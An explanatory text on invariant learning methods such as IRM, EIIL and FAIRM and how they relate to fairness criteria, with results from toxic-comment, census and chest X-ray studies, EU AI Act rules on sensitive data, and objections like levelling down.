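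## Studies of fairness between groups of people

In fairness studies, the environments are groups of people, such as men and women or patients under 40 and over 80, instead of hospitals. The model will usually be used on the same groups that appear in its training data, so the aim is often to treat known groups alike rather than to cope with an unknown one. A difference in accuracy between groups is also a harm in itself, and high average accuracy doesn't make up for missing twice as many tumours in one group as in another.

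Researchers have several definitions of equal treatment, which often conflict. IRM's condition matches only one of them.

### IRM's condition and equal calibration

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* writes the condition as

$$\mathbb E[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\ e_1]=\mathbb E[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\ e_2],$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are any two environments and $h$ is any value of the representation that occurs in both. This follows from IRM's constraint. Under the usual losses, the best prediction for people with representation $h$ is their expected label, so one classifier can be best in both environments only if the expected labels are equal. Its predictions are then calibrated in each environment. Of the people to whom it gives an 80% risk, 80% have the disease, whichever group they belong to.

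Fairness researchers call this criterion sufficiency when the environments are groups of people and a single score takes the place of $\Phi(x)$. Two other criteria are also common. Equalized odds requires that, in each group, the model miss the same share of ill people and wrongly flag the same share of healthy people. Demographic parity requires that the model flag the same share of each group.

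Suppose a screening model gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%, and doctors examine everyone with the higher score. The table describes two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the higher score | 500 | 200 |
| Share of them who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the others who are ill | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Ill people the model misses | 20% | 50% |
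| Healthy people the model flags | 20% | 6% |

A given score corresponds to the same probability of illness in both groups, so the model satisfies sufficiency. But it misses half of the ill people in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. Making the error rates equal would break the calibration. If the model missed 20% of ill people and flagged 20% of healthy people in both groups, 80% of the people flagged in group A would be ill, but only 65% of those flagged in group B, where the disease is less common.

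*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* sets out several correspondences between methods for handling environments and definitions of fairness. A developer who picks one of these methods therefore also picks a definition of fairness.

| What the method tries to achieve | Method | Related fairness criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same expected label for the same representation | IRM | Sufficiency |
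| Same predictions for the same true label | C-DANN | Equalized odds |
| Features that are independent of the group | DANN | Demographic parity |
| Same average loss in every group | V-REx | Equal risk |
| Lowest possible loss in the worst group | Group DRO | Protection of the worst-off group |

A model can satisfy sufficiency while still using group membership. If the input reveals the group, the representation can keep that information, so that no value of $h$ occurs in both groups. The condition then holds trivially, and a flexible classifier can be calibrated separately for each group. Ordinary training (ERM) may achieve sufficiency by itself. Creager and colleagues report that Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt concluded in 2019 that it does so for a class of convex losses, though their theory doesn't cover neural networks.

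DANN is more restrictive because it is designed to remove group information from the features. In the example, the higher score is more common in group A, so a patient's score helps predict their group. Removing all group information would therefore make the score less useful.

IRM's practical penalty, however, can be too weak to ensure sufficiency. Creager and colleagues argue that it minimizes the sufficiency gap when the representation is a single number, but this fails in the example from Kamath and colleagues, where a model that uses both shape and colour has zero penalty. When shape and colour disagree, the model gives the same output in both training environments, although the expected label (on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values agree with shape) is 0.38 in one and 0.50 in the other.

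### Toxic comments

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Creager and colleagues built a counterpart to Colored MNIST from online news comments. In their data, annotators marked about 28% of comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of comments overall. A model can therefore learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

The researchers made this shortcut much stronger by choosing which comments to include. Of the comments about a given group, 80% were toxic in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about the group. Mentioning a group is the spurious feature, like colour in Colored MNIST. The environments stand in for sources such as different online forums, not for the groups.

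They trained logistic regression on sentence representations from a pretrained language model. The error gap in the table is the average of the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates between comments about the group and other comments.

| Group | Training environments: ERM, IRM | Test accuracy: ERM, IRM | Test error gap: ERM, IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 85.3%, 80.6% | 48.2%, 58.1% | 49.6%, 29.8% |
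| Muslim | 84.7%, 81.1% | 48.6%, 57.0% | 48.8%, 32.5% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4%, 78.7% | 55.7%, 60.5% | 38.2%, 23.6% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0%, 80.3% | 63.0%, 62.5% | 26.9%, 25.0% |

IRM improved accuracy and substantially reduced the error gap for three of the four groups. Its accuracy remained far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a fully invariant model. They chose both methods' settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that IRM would work without shifted data for choosing settings.

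They also report smaller gaps in selection rate, for example 2.4% instead of 10.3% for comments about Black people. This is hard to interpret as an improvement, because 10% of comments about the group and 90% of other comments are toxic in the test environment, so a perfect classifier would have a selection gap of 80 points. A classifier that gave every comment the same label would have no gap of either kind and would be right half the time.

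Adragna and colleagues then investigated which feature IRM was using. They represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors in one experiment and by their average in another. Both contain the same information about meaning, but only the sum grows with the length of the comment. With sums, IRM reached 62.3% accuracy in the test environment. With averages, its accuracy was 50% even in the training environments, which is no better than guessing. They concluded that IRM had mainly learned to use comment length.

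Length does not cause toxicity, and the correlation between them would probably not hold on a platform that limits comment length. Length looked invariant only because the two training environments came from the same collection of news comments. Relying on length may still be fairer than relying on the mention of a group, but training data from more varied sources might have ruled it out as an invariant feature.

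### Predicting income without group labels

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* includes a fairness experiment in which models use US census records from 1994 to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Creager and colleagues divided people into four groups by sex and by whether the records listed them as Black. They then resampled the data so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in the training data, with these figures reversed in the test data. None of the methods had the group labels.

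| Method | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ERM | 31.1% |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | 61.3% |
| EIIL | 78.8% |

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains a second model to find examples with high loss and gives them more weight. EIIL, which infers environments from an ordinary model's errors, did much better than ARL. In a separate set of runs, EIIL reached 79.8% with the invariance penalty and 69.2% without it. IRM with randomly chosen environments reached 17.6%, so both the inferred environments and the penalty mattered.

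EIIL's calibration was also more similar across the four groups than ARL's, although some differences remained. Creager and colleagues chose each method's settings using 20 evaluations on the test data, and they describe all the results as overly optimistic. The shift is also far larger than anything in the original records, where 31% of non-Black men and 11% of non-Black women in the training set had high incomes. The experiment is a good test of whether a model relies on group membership, but it doesn't reliably show how much EIIL would improve a real income predictor.

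### Partial invariance and the cost of equality

In *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when environments have too little in common for a single good predictor. They simulated 24 environments, each with two classes whose values are normally distributed around different means. Both means increase by a fixed amount $\delta$ from one environment to the next. A classifier is a single threshold, so a threshold that suits the first environment may be useless in the last.

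Their method divides the environments into sets of neighbours and applies IRM within each set. It is ordinary IRM with one set and reduces to ERM with 24, where each environment gets its own classifier. They measured fairness by how much the error varied across environments, which is closer to V-REx's criterion than to sufficiency.

When neighbouring environments overlapped a lot, IRM had more equal errors but a higher average error. Dividing the environments lowered the average error but made the errors less equal. In one case with little overlap and well-separated classes, dividing the environments improved both the average error and equality.

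The high-overlap case shows that equal error across environments can be worthless. With $\delta=0.1$, equally common classes whose means are one unit apart, and a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold in the middle has an average error of about 29%. It works well in some environments and fails in the rest. A threshold beyond all the data has an error of 50% in every environment, which is perfectly equal but no better than chance.

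The apparent trade-off also depends on how the classifiers are used. The published formulas evaluate each threshold on all 24 environments. If each person instead received the classifier for their own environment, the 24 thresholds would make almost no errors in any environment, and the trade-off would disappear. This requires knowing each person's environment at test time, a problem that Choraria and colleagues recognize and leave to future work, along with the choice of how to divide real data.

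### FAIRM and unseen groups

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, prove a guarantee that can extend to groups absent from the training data. Their method accepts a representation $\Phi$ only if, for every prediction rule $u$ in a chosen class, the averages

$$\mathbb E\bigl[u(\Phi(x^e))\,y^e\bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb E\bigl[u(\Phi(x^e))^2\bigr]$$

are the same in every training environment $e$. The first measures how predictions vary with the outcome, and the second measures their overall size. The method then picks the accepted representation and rule with the lowest training error.

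The guarantee depends on a diversity condition, which requires that whenever either average for a representation differs between any two environments, including unseen ones, one of the averages for that representation also differs between two of the training environments. Suppose a blood marker has the same relation to a disease in every recorded group but a different one in an unrecorded group. The condition then fails, and the method may keep the marker.

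The predictions are calibrated in every environment when the condition holds and the class of rules can express the true relation between the representation and the outcome. Li and Zhang prove that neither ERM nor minimizing the worst training error guarantees this.

FAIRM's constraints are stricter than sufficiency. In the screening example, the average squared score is 0.34 in group A and 0.16 in group B. FAIRM would reject the score because of this difference, even though the score is equally well calibrated in both groups. The method therefore has trouble when groups differ in overall risk.

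In simulations with 400 features, FAIRM's worst prediction error and its calibration error both fell as the number of training environments rose from 4 to 12. The calibration measure compared only the average outcome with the average prediction in each environment, so overestimates for some people could cancel underestimates for others.

Li and Zhang also tested FAIRM on handwritten digits with frames whose shade was misleading. In the hardest test environment, FAIRM's error in telling 1 from 7 was 1.48%, compared with 1.53% for ERM. In telling 0 from 6, FAIRM's error was 0.98%, compared with 1.19% for ERM. These gains are small, and none of the experiments used data about people.

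### Medical images at new hospitals

In the largest of these studies, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For three diseases, they measured the gap between groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. For a fourth task, deciding that an X-ray shows nothing wrong, they measured the gap in how often the model declared ill patients healthy.

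With ERM, the gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. The networks' features contained a lot of information about patients' age, race and sex. Networks whose features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the task of identifying patients with nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't establish that the networks used this information to make their predictions.

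On new patients from the same source, group DRO and DANN could close the gaps with little loss in overall performance. But making error rates more equal usually made calibration less equal, the same conflict as in the screening example. For age, the correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85.

Equal error rates between groups also often failed to carry over to new hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic. In five of them, models with smaller gaps between groups on the original data source tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably.

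The models that stayed fairest at new sites were often those whose features contained the least information about patients' groups. Developers can therefore use data from the original source alone to choose a model, although they need group labels in that data to measure this information. The study didn't include IRM, so its results are evidence about group-based training in general, not about IRM's penalty. An earlier version, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), suggests that monitoring a model after deployment may be more useful than guarantees made beforehand.

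*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can itself create bias. This could happen, for example, if a real sign of disease is more common in one group, so that hiding the group also hides the sign.

*DuetMoE* (2026) describes a different problem, that a model can perform poorly for some patients even when its average performance is similar across groups. Its method combines adjustments for each group with clinical information about each patient. When outlining structures in images, the method raised the 25th-percentile score within groups by up to 11.5 points over the strongest alternatives.

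### Objections to collecting varied data about people

Some objections concern collecting data from different groups and recording each person's group, so they would apply even if developers then trained with ERM.

Invariance across the recorded groups guarantees nothing for people whose group is missing from the data unless an assumption such as FAIRM's diversity condition holds, and a developer can't check that assumption without data from the missing group. Inferring groups doesn't help, because no method can infer a group with no members in the data. Switching to ERM wouldn't give these people a guarantee either, so this is a reason to collect data from the missing groups.

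Existing collections fall well short of what this would take. Only two of the six X-ray collections in Yang and colleagues' study report race. Even when a group is present, it may have too few cases to measure the model's performance reliably. About 3.4% of the images in MIMIC-CXR show a collapsed lung, so 1,000 images from a small group would contain about 34 cases. If the model misses 20% of them, the standard error of that miss rate is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between groups could easily go undetected.

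Group labels can also be too crude or wrong. In MIMIC-CXR, 20.3% of images belong to patients whose recorded race is "other". If miss rates differ by 30 points between two groups of the same size with the same number of ill people, but a random 20% of each group is recorded as belonging to the other, the measured gap would be only 18 points. A method could make the recorded groups look equal while leaving a real difference between the people in them.

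#### Methods that avoid group labels

When group labels are sensitive or unavailable, developers can try to train fairer models without them. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes a training penalty that needs no demographic labels. The penalty spreads evidence of disease across more of a network's internal units, so that one unit doesn't respond both to disease and to membership of a favoured group. On eye scans, the difference in false-positive rates fell from 12.7% to 1.8% between age groups and from 15.7% to 10.7% between racial groups. The researchers still needed group labels to measure these improvements.

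Inferred groups may also correspond poorly to groups of people. In EIIL's experiment on toxic comments, tuning selected a reference model that gave every comment the same prediction, so the two inferred environments were the toxic and non-toxic comments. Accuracy for the worst-served identity still rose, but EIIL did not identify which identities the model served badly. The tuning also relied on identity labels.

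#### What EU law allows

Data-protection law in the European Union restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. Article 4a of the AI Act now makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect people's rights with suitable safeguards and meet every condition in the article. The first condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective.

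The article is one of the changes made by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the AI Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act leaves general data-protection law unaffected except in Article 4a and one other article.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary of the legislation, also describes permission for organizations that use high-risk systems, and for providers and users of other AI systems and models. The permission applies to them only if the possible bias is likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The summary says the processing must be "necessary", while Article 4a's rule for high-risk providers says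 "strictly necessary", so a developer outside that category should check the regulation's wording before relying on the summary.

EU law lets developers use sensitive group labels for fairness in some circumstances, but it doesn't give them a general right to collect ethnic data as environment labels. A developer who wanted the labels only to improve average accuracy at new hospitals would struggle to describe that as bias correction.

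The exception is controversial. In January 2026, before the changes were final, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary and within a clearly limited scope, according to the National Law Review. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, says the final changes weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), by the disability-rights organization EDF, also lists the change as problematic.

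#### Who supplies the data

Collecting equal amounts of data from every group places a greater burden on members of small groups. White patients account for 61.0% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and Asian patients for 3.1%. In a population with those proportions, a developer recruiting equal numbers from both groups would be about 20 times as likely to recruit any given Asian patient as any given white patient. If the current model already serves the smaller group badly, its members would give up more privacy and time to fix a problem they didn't cause.

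Developers can reduce this burden by paying participants, collecting data only from groups whose results are poor or uncertain, and making better use of the data they have. *FairGen* (2026) adds synthetic medical images to the training set. In one comparison, this raised the area under the ROC curve for men, the worse-served group, from 0.71 to 0.74. However, image generators learn from real examples, so synthetic images can't fully replace real data from a group that is almost absent from the training set.

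### Objections to the invariance constraint

Other objections accept that the data should be varied but reject what an invariance method does with it.

A constraint can produce equality by making some people worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. In the screening example, a developer could equalize the miss rates by ignoring three of every eight flags in group A. The model would then miss half of the ill people in each group, which adds 150 missed cases in group A and helps no one in group B.

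IRM can also make people worse off, even though it isn't designed to equalize miss rates. Suppose a positive blood test means a 90% chance of disease in one group and 70% in another, and the model has no other information about a patient's group. IRM would have to discard the test or give it less influence, and patients in both groups could lose a useful diagnosis. If the model were given each patient's group, it could predict the correct risk for both groups and still satisfy sufficiency.

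A worst-group objective avoids levelling down that helps no group. Group DRO minimizes the highest loss in any group, so harming a better-off group does not in itself improve the objective. It may still accept worse results for one group if this helps the worst-off group, and it needs group labels. *FairGen* reports that its gap narrowed mainly because the weaker group improved, not because the stronger one declined. A simple way to check for levelling down is to report each group's results before and after a change.

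Sufficiency may also be the wrong goal for the decision being made. A model that is equally calibrated across groups but misses half the ill people in one group and a fifth in another may be unacceptable for cancer screening. IRM's penalty would not correct this, so a developer who cares most about missed cases should measure and constrain those directly. The penalty also doesn't guarantee equal calibration on new people, because a large network can satisfy it by fitting every training label.

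Finally, the labels may be unfair. Adragna and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to call a comment toxic if it involves certain demographic groups. A model that is perfectly calibrated to those labels reproduces the annotators' bias, and a fairness measure based on the same labels can't detect it. Creager and colleagues warn that new algorithms may be unable to undo unfairness that comes from how people defined the task or collected the data. Collecting more comments would not help unless annotators also labeled them differently.
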